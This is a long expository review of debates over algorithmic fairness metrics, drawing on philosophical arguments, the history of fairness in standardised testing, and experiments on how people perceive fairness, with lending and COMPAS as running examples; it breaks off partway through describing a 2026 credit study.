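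Sufficiency is the view that what matters is whether people have enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, illustrate it with an example based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If each person got four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight.

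A provider could apply a sufficiency standard by requiring each group's average benefit to reach a threshold, as the 2022 framework does. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi show how this can go wrong. Suppose 95% of one group have slightly more than they need to survive and the rest have far less, while 95% of another group have slightly less than they need and the rest have far more. The first group's average can then be below the threshold and the second's above it, even though nearly everyone in the second group has too little to survive. It is better to count the people in each group who have enough.

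Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, think equality depends mainly on whether people can deal with one another as equals, without domination or contempt, rather than on distribution. Approval rates can provide evidence about this, since a group that the lender turns away four times in five may well have a lower standing in society. But a relational egalitarian may care more about whether the lender explains its refusals, which the metrics don't measure, than about a few points of approval rate. Drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly objects that a single metric leaves out "power structures and social dynamics". Hertweck and colleagues agree, and warn practitioners not to treat passing a metric as proof of justice.

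### Whether the data show people as they are

People who agree on all four of the framework's questions may still choose different metrics, because they disagree about the data. A lender wants to know who is able to repay, but it has records only of who did. One assumption, known as "what you see is what you get", is that the records show people as they are. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike and any gap between them in the records is a distortion.

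Suppose two of the lender's directors believe that equally creditworthy people should have an equal chance of a loan. One trusts the records, which show 500 creditworthy applicants in A and 200 in B. He finds that 80% of them in each group get a loan and concludes that the lender is fair. The other believes that B also has 500 creditworthy applicants and that the records miss 300 of them, perhaps because earlier lenders charged people in B interest rates that anyone would have struggled to pay. The lender approves only 200 people in B, so by her count at most 40% of B's creditworthy applicants get a loan, compared with 80% in A. She concludes that the lender is unfair, even though she shares the first director's moral principle and is judging the same decisions.

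The second director cannot measure equal opportunity directly, because nobody knows who the missing 300 are, but she can check approval rates. If the groups are alike, and if creditworthy and uncreditworthy people each have the same chances in both groups, the approval rates must be equal. She therefore asks for statistical parity. Checking for it can help her detect a problem, but equal rates don't guarantee equal opportunity, because the lender could equalise them by approving the wrong people in B.

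The same disagreement affects the COMPAS dispute, where anyone who thinks that arrest records reflect biased policing has reason to distrust both sides' figures. Heidari and colleagues note more generally that equalised odds treats people with the same recorded outcome as equally deserving, although past injustice may have affected those outcomes. The impossibility theorems also matter less if the groups are in fact alike, because the true base rates would then be equal and the metrics would conflict only on the recorded data.

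"We're all equal" can be a moral claim as well as a factual one. A third director might accept that fewer people in B can repay today, but blame poor schools and a lack of inherited wealth, which he thinks the lender should not count against anyone. He too would ask for statistical parity, but for luck-egalitarian reasons. More accurate records would therefore give him no reason to change his metric, though they might persuade the second director to change hers.

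### How well the mapping holds

Theories of justice correspond only loosely to fairness metrics. Hertweck and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the theories mostly concern individuals, whereas the metrics compare groups. Egalitarianism in its ideal form would give every equally deserving person the same benefit. Real systems always fall short of this, and in the paper's account, a group metric measures whether the shortfall is greater for one group than for another.

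They give two examples to show that these are separate matters. In the first, a bank clerk decides each loan application by tossing a coin. This passes statistical parity and equalised odds, as the lottery in the mortgage example does, but it treats equally deserving people very differently. In the second, a teacher marks students whose work all deserves a B, giving a C to everyone in one small group and a B to everyone else. Grades vary little across the class, so the distribution is close to equal, but comparing the group averages reveals the bias.

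This account helps explain why people with different theories can end up with the same metric. Suppose one pill cures a disease and half a pill does nothing. Someone who believes in sufficiency wants everyone to get a pill. If there are too few, a natural check for bias is whether the same share of each group gets one. This is a test of equality, even though sufficiency doesn't value equality in itself. Likewise, if a loan is all that a creditworthy applicant needs, and only creditworthy applicants have a claim to one, the check for bias is equal opportunity. A desert theorist can arrive at the same metric, and so can someone who simply thinks a provider should avoid doing harm. So a provider that announces it has adopted equal opportunity has not revealed which of these views it holds, and users who share its metric may disagree with its reasons.

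Conversely, people who hold the same theory can need more than one metric. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six workers, three in each of two groups, who earn between €10 and €60 an hour. In one version, the two groups alternate up the pay scale. In the other, members of one group earn €10, €20 and €30, and members of the other earn €40, €50 and €60. The lowest wage is the same in both versions, so the two are equal under maximin, but someone who also worries about bias between groups will prefer the first. Hertweck and colleagues suggest testing for this bias by checking either whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the population, or whether the worst-off 5% of each group fare equally well. A system can pass the first test and fail the second if both groups have the same share of people at the bottom but those in one group are much poorer.

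They present this as their own interpretation and acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of fairness. A critic could reply that some egalitarians object to inequality between groups in itself, not just as a sign of bias. Even so, the example of the coin-tossing clerk shows that passing a group metric is not enough to satisfy the theory of justice behind it.

### Levelling down

A provider can make two groups equal by making the better-off group worse off. Our lender could reach statistical parity by cutting its approvals in A from 500 to 200. If the people it still approved repaid at the same rate as before, 240 creditworthy people in A would lose their loans and nobody in B would gain one. Philosophers raise the levelling-down objection against the view that equality is valuable in itself, because that view implies such a change is an improvement in at least one respect even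 though it benefits nobody.

The lender could instead level approvals up by raising them in B to 500. Only 200 people in B would repay, so at least 300 would default. On the illustrative scores, the average benefit in B would fall from 1.36 points to 0.5 at best. The change would raise the average benefit in B only if a default did less than about 1.7 points of harm, when a repaid loan is worth 10. Whether parity helps the group it is meant to help therefore depends on what we count as a benefit.

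In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes a hospital with a drug that improves the last year of life for cancer patients unless it causes side effects. Patients score 0 if the drug works without side effects, −0.4 if they go untreated and −0.8 if they suffer side effects. The hospital treats only patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, because only they can expect to benefit. Patients from a minority group are more prone to side effects, so a smaller share of them receive the drug. To reach statistical parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, withhold it from majority patients whom it would probably help, or do some of both. Treating a minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would lower their expected score from −0.4 to −0.56. Withholding the drug from a majority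 patient with a 70% chance would lower theirs from −0.24 to −0.4.

Baumann and colleagues invented the numbers and set the hospital's cut-off at exactly the point where patients stop benefiting. If cost had led the hospital to turn away minority patients who would have benefited, moving towards parity could have helped them. The example still shows that statistical parity can harm people when the decision is not equally good for everyone who receives it. Baumann and colleagues prefer maximin here, which would not require the hospital to harm either group.

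Hertweck and colleagues note that egalitarians such as G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as an account of what justice is, before any compromise with other values. Such egalitarians can reply that levelling down makes the distribution fairer but is still wrong, because people's welfare matters too. This answers the charge of absurdity, but it means that fairness alone cannot justify a provider's decision. The objection also has less force when the supply is fixed. If a university has 100 places, a place it takes from one group goes to someone in another, so at least one person gains.

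Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have proposed replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. If our lender had to approve at least 30% of each group, it would need 100 more approvals in B and could leave A's approvals unchanged. The rule removes the incentive to equalize rates by lowering the higher one, but it permits any inequality above the minimum. A provider could approve 100% of one group and 30% of another, which many people would still call unfair. The extra approvals also might not benefit the people who receive them.

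Baumann and colleagues suggest combining equality with a safeguard that no group may be worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. This rules out levelling down, but it may leave no acceptable option. Suppose again that a loan helps only when the borrower repays it and that every applicant has a claim to that help. The lender now helps 40% of applicants in A but can help at most 20% in B. Until more people in B can repay, the lender must either accept the inequality or make people in A worse off.

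## Whether argument can establish one correct metric

Long before the COMPAS dispute, American researchers spent a decade looking for the right fairness metric for the standardised tests that universities and employers used to choose students and staff.

### The debate on fair tests

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and critics soon asked whether the tests these institutions used broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. Between 1966 and 1976, researchers proposed many of today's fairness metrics, proved that some of them conflict, and then largely gave up the search for one correct metric.

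T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, made the first formal proposal. She called a test biased if a single formula for predicting all applicants' university grades from their scores consistently predicted grades too high or too low for some group. This is close to calibration, since a given score on an unbiased test predicts the same grades regardless of group. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that Black students got lower grades than the SAT predicted.

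In 1971 Robert Thorndike shifted attention from the test to how an institution uses it. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same for every group. Our lender meets this standard because it approves 500 applicants in group A, where 500 are creditworthy, and 200 in group B, where 200 are. An institution with a single cut-off often would not meet it, so Thorndike allowed a different cut-off for each group.

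Richard Darlington showed in the same year how far apart the proposals were. He asked how strongly a fair test's scores may correlate with group membership. Let r be the correlation between group membership and true performance, and s the correlation between test scores and true performance:

| Definition of a fair test | Correlation allowed between group and score | If r = 0.2 and s = 0.5 | Nearest modern metric |
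|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | r / s | 0.4 | Calibration |
| Thorndike's | r | 0.2 | None |
| Group makes no difference among people who perform equally well | r × s | 0.1 | Equalised odds |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 | 0 | Statistical parity |

The first three definitions agree only if the test is perfect (s = 1) or performance is unrelated to group (r = 0). As the test gets worse, the correlation allowed between group and score rises under Cleary's definition and falls under the third. If s fell to 0.25, Cleary's definition would allow a correlation of 0.8, while the third would allow only 0.05. Thorndike's definition lies between them, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

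Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, and Robert Linn described predictive parity that year without endorsing it. In 1976, Petersen and Novick described equalised odds in a journal issue devoted to the subject, but rejected it, partly because they wrongly believed it required equal base rates. They wanted each institution to state how much it valued reducing disadvantage and then select the applicants who produced the most value overall, instead of comparing group rates. Research on how to define a fair test seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards.

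Cole wrote in 2001 that the field had never found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair, and that experts and the public often held different views of fairness. Statistics could show what each definition required and where definitions conflicted, but not which one to prefer. Several of the researchers had said so at the time. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's "value system is deeply involved" in judging whether a test is used fairly.

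Testers did adopt a narrower check, called differential item functioning. It flags a question if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A reviewer then looks for the cause and may drop the question. Testers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so they can use the check without agreeing on whether the whole test is fair.

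In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without any public debate, to rank applicants' scores only against those of others in their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. It became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991. The ban ended the dispute even though the experts had never agreed on a definition of fairness.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden surveys eleven metrics and argues that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. He calls a predictor unfair if it is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to.

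If fairness requires satisfying a metric, a perfectly fair predictor will always satisfy it. Hedden therefore describes a predictor that he thinks nobody could call unfair, and checks which metrics it fails.

In a thought experiment, everyone receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor gives each person the score on their coin's label, so the owner of a coin marked 0.75 scores 75%, and it predicts heads whenever the score is above 50%. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact, the coin's chance of landing heads. No other method could be expected to do as well.

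Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads:

| Metric | Room A | Room B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% | No |
| Equal false positive rates | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% | No |
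| Equal opportunity | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% | No |
| Predictive parity | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% | No |
| Equal overall error rates | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% | No |
| Calibration within groups | Scores match outcomes | Scores match outcomes | Yes |

The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so the impossibility theorems do not explain these failures. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%, which makes their flips harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the metrics the predictor fails is a requirement of fairness.

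Calibration passes this test, but that alone does not show that fairness requires it. Hedden separately argues for requiring it because, without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups, which seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and he allows that failing one of the other metrics may be evidence that something is wrong.

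### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Lily Hu attacks Hedden's reason for favouring calibration. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups, and a tool calibrated for some of them is usually miscalibrated for others. Her example is Emily, a white 20-year-old woman whom a tool gives a risk score of 8 out of 10. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex:

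| People who score 8 | Share who have the predicted trait |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

A judge cannot tell from calibration by race which of these figures applies to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the tool for more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect tool gets wrong also form a group.

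A defender of calibration could reply that it only requires White and Black people who score 8 to have the trait equally often as groups, regardless of Emily's own case. Hu thinks this is little comfort to Emily, who wants to know whether the tool treats her fairly. Calibration may still be useful to a court that wants to know whether the scores consistently mislead judges about one race, and Hu leaves open that it has some other justification.

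Hu's objection removes the main reason for thinking that calibration tells us something about fairness to individuals that the other metrics do not. It does not help the other metrics, because it applies equally to anyone who infers from a group's false positive rate that a particular member was treated unfairly. It also leaves Hedden's case against those metrics intact, because each coin's label gives its owner's own chance of heads, so no question about reference classes arises.

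Hedden himself raises another difficulty for calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A predictor can then be calibrated only by scoring people according to their room. If the rooms were races, many people would call that unfair. Hedden is inclined to give up the rule against using group membership. By contrast, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that when base rates differ, a tool can sometimes violate calibration without being unfair.

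### Whether rooms are like races

Hedden accepts that his rooms are unlike real social groups. Nobody has suffered oppression for being in room B, and the room has no effect on anyone's coin, whereas race affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police. But he argues that a single counterexample is enough to show that a metric is not a requirement of fairness.

This is right if the metric is supposed to apply to every possible grouping. But someone could make the narrower claim that fairness requires equalised odds between groups that a society has treated unjustly, and an example about random rooms cannot refute that. A summary of the paper *People are not coins*, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the metrics are not requirements for every system, but argues that they remain relevant to most systems in use today and may even be necessary for some.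 One obvious difference from the example is that a lender has no label stating an applicant's chance of repaying and has to estimate it from records about other people.

Hedden's example therefore shows that no metric other than calibration is required everywhere. People who defend a metric only for particular groups or uses still need an argument for it, and several philosophers have tried to give one.

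### The cost of mistakes

In his 2020 paper *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Robert Long starts from the fact that any imperfect procedure puts people at risk of a wrong decision. He thinks a procedure is fair if its cut-offs give proper weight to the interests of everyone who bears that risk. He argues that once the cut-offs are right, fairness requires calibration but not equal false positive rates.

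In Long's example, the organisers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall but can measure only stride length. A given stride predicts height equally well for men and women, and the organisers exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. Among people who would have fitted, they exclude 40 of the 80 men (50%) and 20 of the 100 women (20%). To equalise these rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, although both were equally likely to be too tall. Long thinks this would make the procedure less fair.

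According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long thinks that cut-offs should differ between groups if mistakes harm one group more than another. A needlessly high bail, for instance, may do more harm to people who are already poor. Applying this principle requires someone to weigh these harms, so two people who accept it could choose different cut-offs because they disagree about how bad a week in jail is compared with a burglary.

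David Gray Grant objects that the evidence misrepresents some people. Two defendants may be equally unlikely to reoffend, but if one lives in a poor neighbourhood where many people reoffend, a calibrated tool that uses addresses will give her a higher score. She may have no way to show that she is different from her neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people suffer it more often, because disadvantage tends to leave them with fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. He therefore defends a version of equalised odds.

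Grant's version sorts people by whether they qualify at the time of the decision, not by what happens later. This gives him an answer to Hedden. If a person qualifies by holding a coin that favours heads, Hedden's predictor classifies everyone in both rooms correctly, so it satisfies equalised odds. But the change makes the metric hard to use. Broward County's records show who was arrested within two years but not who was low-risk on the day of the hearing, so an auditor cannot calculate Grant's error rates from them.

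Both philosophers could appeal to the maxim that we should treat like cases alike. Long counts two people as alike when the evidence about them is the same, whereas Grant does so when the truth about them is the same. The maxim does not settle which of these matters. In practice a judge can act only on the evidence, which favours Long's view, but the defendant in the poor neighbourhood still suffers because of other people's conduct.

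### Errors as evidence of unfairness

A more modest approach treats a metric as a warning sign. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Deciding what to do means weighing one kind of mistake against another. Airports search many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. Hellman holds that, within a given setting, an institution should weigh these mistakes the same way for every group.

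She proposes checking this by dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate. For COMPAS the result is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though wrongly flagging someone counted as a less serious mistake than failing to flag them if the defendant was Black, but a more serious one if the defendant was white. For our lender the ratio is 1 in A and 0.25 in B, as though the lender were more worried about defaults in B.

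Hellman warns that these appearances can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court would produce a very different ratio from usual, even with the same standard of proof. Similarly, Hedden's predictor has a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though it uses the same cut-off in both.

Hellman therefore says that unequal ratios suggest unfairness without proving it. They give a provider a reason to check whether its data are accurate and whether the tool is making an earlier injustice worse, for instance by penalising people who left school early because their schools were bad. One could object that unequal base rates already give the provider a reason to check, and that the ratio adds no information about their cause. Hellman answers that the ratio shows how the difference in base rates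 affects people, which strengthens the case for spending money on better data. That is a good reason to calculate the ratio, but a provider and its critics could agree on it and still disagree about whether the system is fair.

Babic and Johnson King, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, think fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat differences in the balance of false positives and false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Equal care is an attractive ideal, and it explains why a lender who was careless about one group would wrong its members even if few of them lost a loan. But the rooms example also counts against treating these differences as evidence, since they would suggest unequal care for people in different rooms even if the predictor ignored the rooms altogether.

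### Base rates and background injustice

Benjamin Eva proposes a different requirement, called base-rate tracking. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) defines it as the requirement that the difference between two groups' average risk scores equal the difference between their base rates. Our lender's average scores for A and B would have to be 30 percentage points apart. A larger gap would exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a smaller one would understate it. Eva's reason is that any difference in how a system treats two groups needs a corresponding difference in the groups themselves.

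Every calibrated score passes this test, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Some uncalibrated scores also pass, such as scores averaging 60% in A and 30% in B. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that even this weaker requirement conflicts with equalised odds. The reasoning is similar to that for calibrated scores. If defaulters have the same average score in A and B, and repayers do too, the groups' averages can differ by as much as their base rates do only when every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores 0%.

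Hu raises the reference class problem against Eva as well, since a group's base rate may be weak evidence about a particular applicant. Another objection is that fairness sometimes requires people to ignore real differences. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose a higher risk, and many people think this is fairer than singling out the riskier ones. This objection applies only to the half of Eva's requirement that forbids too small a gap.

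Eva also explains why a rule about individuals cannot simply replace the metrics. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2012, under which similar people should get similar predictions. To apply it, a lender must decide which applicants are similar. If the lender uses a second algorithm to do this, someone has to establish that this algorithm is fair. If people decide, they have to agree on whether two applicants with the same income but different family wealth are similar.

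In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Rush Stewart (2024) suggests comparing metrics by their ideals, meaning what each would require if it held for every possible grouping of the population. Calibration would require perfect prediction. Equalised odds would require only that everyone with the predicted trait get the same score as each other, and likewise everyone without it. A tool that gave all repayers a low score and all defaulters a high one would pass. Stewart concludes that treating like cases alike is not enough for fairness. Grant can accept this conclusion, though, because he defends equalised odds as one requirement among others.

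According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the provider could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. They argue that using such a model reinforces the injustice that disadvantaged the group. This explains why an accuracy gap between races can matter when the same gap between rooms does not. However, it may miss the complaint that began the debate. ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, a much smaller gap than the one in false positive rates, because the tool's mistakes about the two groups ran in opposite directions. People will also disagree about how much accuracy it is reasonable to give up for one group to improve it for another.

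Fabian Beigang tries to resolve the conflict between metrics instead of choosing one. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023) proposes comparing people who are alike in every respect except group membership. If a bank compares only applicants from groups A and B with the same income, savings and debts, their repayment rates should be much closer, and predictive parity and equalised odds may then both hold. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, pursue the same goal by weakening calibration until it is compatible with equalised odds.

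The main objection to matching is that race and sex may not be separable from a person's other traits. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann point out that society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and argue that such patterns are part of what sex is as a social category. If they are right, comparing only men and women who studied mathematics removes some of what the comparison should capture. Even if they are wrong, matching applicants on income would not satisfy someone who complains that discrimination has lowered the incomes of people in B.

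### Rejecting the search for a metric

Some critics think all of these proposals answer the wrong question. Ben Green's 2021 paper *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* distinguishes formal from substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns only whether a single decision treats groups equally. Substantive fairness also covers the social conditions that make the groups different and the consequences that depend on the decision. Changing either the conditions or the consequences offers a way out of the conflict between metrics. A government can reduce the inequality that produces different base rates, or make a bad score less harmful, for instance by offering high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them.

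Green extends this approach in *Algorithmic Realism* (MIT Press, October 2026), a handbook for data scientists. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, describes the book's contrast between "algorithmic formalism", which judges an algorithm by its mathematical properties, and a realism that starts from a social problem. When Green worked with Boston's emergency services, the obvious task was to distribute ambulances better, but the data showed that many callers needed social services more than urgent medical care. Green proposed a separate team for these callers, which helped them and freed ambulances for other emergencies. Someone who compared only response times between neighbourhoods could have missed this solution.

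Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now doubts that fairness is the right frame. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no difference between Black and white defendants. People could still object that the state should not detain anyone for a crime they might commit, or that defendants cannot understand or challenge their scores. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant, so no comparison between groups can answer them.

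Narayanan cites a video hiring tool that gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, so the burden falls mainly on poorer workers, and an audit of a single tool cannot detect this.

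Metrics can still be useful despite these criticisms, and Narayanan himself regards them as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system. The criticisms also leave the disagreement about values unresolved, because Green's approach requires people to decide which inequalities are unjust and who should bear the burden of reducing them. They may find that harder to agree on than a false positive rate.

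### Four kinds of agreement

The most ambitious form of consensus on fairness would be one metric for every system. Hedden's argument comes closest to supporting this, but he does not think calibration is enough, even if every system must satisfy it. A lender could satisfy it by giving every applicant their group's base rate as a score. Hedden, Eva and Grant all defend their metrics as necessary conditions, so even if one of them is right, a provider would still have to work out what else fairness may require.

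A second possibility, agreement on one metric for each context, is more plausible because the same error can have different effects in different contexts. Being wrongly rated high-risk is bad for a defendant if it leads to jail, but not if it leads to free job training. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. This principle could produce different metrics in different settings. But two people could accept it and still disagree about a loan, if one thinks only repayment justifies unequal outcomes and the other thinks it also matters why someone cannot repay.

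People might instead agree only on clear violations. Suppose our lender demanded an 80% chance of repayment from applicants in B but only 60% from those in A, with nothing to justify the difference. Supporters of statistical parity would object, and so would Long and Hellman. Narayanan mentions real cases in which providers accepted that something was wrong. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs after finding gender bias in it, and a British police force changed a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. Testers' checks on individual questions rest on similarly limited agreement. Such agreement does not help with COMPAS, where each side can point to a metric that supports it.

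People could agree on a procedure for choosing the metric, such as a vote, while still disagreeing about the metric. A procedure can determine what institutions may do without resolving the disagreement over what is fair, as Congress's ban on race-norming shows. The ban does not show that the losing side accepted the result, and people may also disagree about which procedure to use.

### Reasonable disagreement

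In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gave an influential explanation of why careful and well-meaning people disagree. He called the sources of disagreement the "burdens of judgement". The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on what matters but weigh it differently. Their concepts may be vague in hard cases, and their life experience affects how they interpret evidence and values. There may be good reasons of different kinds on both sides. No institution can make room for every value, so people have to choose between them.

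Rawls was mainly thinking of religious and philosophical doctrines, but most of these burdens affect the choice of a metric too. Rearrest figures are poor evidence of who commits crimes. A judge and a defendant may both care about public safety and liberty, yet weigh a needless detention differently. Someone the police have often stopped for no reason may interpret a high arrest rate differently from someone who has never met a police officer. "Treat like cases alike" is vague enough to support both Long and Grant. The impossibility theorems give an unusually exact example of values that one institution cannot satisfy together.

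Rawls thought some disagreement was unreasonable, because people can be biased, careless or self-interested. Northpointe had a commercial reason to prefer a metric that its product met, but that does not make its argument wrong. Some disagreements may be only apparent. Hu notes that Hedden discusses fairness to individuals because of their group, Eva discusses fairness to groups, and Long discusses fair procedures. They often reply to one another as though they meant the same thing, but some of their conclusions may be compatible.

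Disagreement over fairness metrics does not show that no metric is correct or that each person's choice is a matter of taste. Nineteenth-century doctors disagreed about whether washing their hands prevented childbed fever, and one side was right. Rawls denied that the burdens of judgement were an argument for scepticism. These burdens explain why people might not find or recognise the right answer, even if one exists.

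A sceptic could reply that the doctors' dispute was about facts, which further evidence could settle, while no experiment can show how much a false positive matters. If informed people still disagree after settling the facts, perhaps there is nothing left to discover. But moral argument has narrowed the options, though not to one. Hedden gave a strong reason not to require equal error rates for every possible grouping, and Hu showed that calibration guarantees individuals less than its supporters had claimed.

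Even if one metric were correct, that would be of limited help to a provider. Hellman expects people to offer well-reasoned arguments for different conceptions of fairness. A lender could choose the right metric, give good reasons for it, and still face an applicant who had considered those reasons and rejected them.

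## Which metrics people prefer, and why they disagree

Moral argument has not produced a metric that every careful person accepts, but the public might still prefer one metric over the others. Researchers have tested this by showing people the decisions of imaginary systems and asking which are fair. The favoured metric varies between experiments, partly because people disagree and partly because the experiments offered different choices.

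### The early experiments

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) described a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it. Participants rated three ways of dividing the money: everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, half each, and shares in proportion to the repayment rates. If the rates were 70% and 40%, the proportional split would give the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

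The first experiment had 200 American participants, who each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates, ranging from 55% and 50% to 100% and 20%. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for every pair, but fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant only for the two pairs with the smallest gaps. In a second experiment, 1,800 other people also learned each applicant's race, and the proportional split was again the most popular overall. When the gap in repayment rates was large, participants thought it fairer to give everything to the stronger applicant than to split the money equally, but only if the stronger applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action.

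The proportional rule is called "calibrated fairness" in these experiments, but it has nothing to do with calibration within groups. The experiments also provide little evidence about the metrics in the COMPAS dispute, because they compared two individuals instead of two groups, and because money can be divided, while a judge must either release a defendant or not.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) compared group metrics with people's choices in two scenarios, one about criminal risk and one about skin cancer, in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. Of the metrics they considered, statistical parity came closest in both scenarios, even when the researchers explained the alternatives. Those alternatives included predictive parity and equal false positive rates, according to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies by Starke, Baleis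 and colleagues (2021). The review also covers an experiment by Harrison and colleagues, in which people judging criminal justice algorithms preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy.

### Experiments with more detailed choices

In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 people in the United States to rate scholarship rankings. Each ranking listed eight students from two groups, with their grades. The first student received $8,000, the second $7,000 and so on down to $1,000. The researchers built the rankings around two versions of statistical parity, NDKL and ARP. NDKL checks whether each group has a proportional share of the top place, the top two, the top three and so on, with most weight on the highest places. ARP compares every student with every student in the other group and checks whether each group's students rank higher equally often.

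Participants paid more attention to grades than to either kind of parity. In one ranking, all four students from one group stood above all four from the other, so the first group received $26,000 and the second $10,000. This ranking got the worst possible score on both metrics. Participants still favoured it, along with a ranking that satisfied both metrics perfectly, because both rankings followed the order of the grades. They also tended to prefer NDKL to ARP, but Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the NDKL rankings being closer to grade order.

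Race significantly affected how participants rated two of the rankings. One ordered students by grade, which put six students from one group above two from the other. When the higher-scoring group was Black, 92% of participants rated this ranking positively, compared with 70% when that group was white. As in the loan experiment, people were more willing to reward merit alone when this favoured Black candidates.

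Yokota and Nakao (2025) inferred people's preferences from their choices in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*. They gave 837 American crowdworkers twenty choices between two imaginary job-matching models. Each time, participants saw ten applicants' race and expertise, whether each applicant had been hired, and what each model had predicted. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics, then grouped people with similar weights:

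| People | Gave most weight to | Gave least weight to |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | A low false positive rate | Positive predictions being right |
| 368 | Positive predictions being right | A low false positive rate |
| 41 | Equal opportunity, and positive predictions for skilled applicants | Statistical parity |
| 29 | No metric clearly | Equal opportunity, and positive predictions for skilled applicants |
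| 22 | Statistical parity and a low false positive rate | Equal opportunity |

The two largest groups, 89% of the participants, showed no clear preference on any fairness metric. They differed over the same two quantities as ProPublica and Northpointe, but they were judging a model's overall performance instead of comparing races.

These results are tentative. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, especially as the metrics overlap and the two models never differed on more than two applicants, so a person who cared about equal opportunity could easily have seemed indifferent to it. Also, 94.8% of the participants said they had developed a machine learning model. Either this was a very unusual group of crowdworkers or some of their answers were unreliable.

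The credit study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), *I think this is fair*, had far fewer participants but gave each of them nearly two hours. The researchers analysed the choices of 26 people without AI expertise. Using data on German loan applicants, participants chose which attributes to check for unfairness, matched each one with a metric, and set the largest gap they would accept. The software explained eight metrics in plain language, and participants could also define their own.

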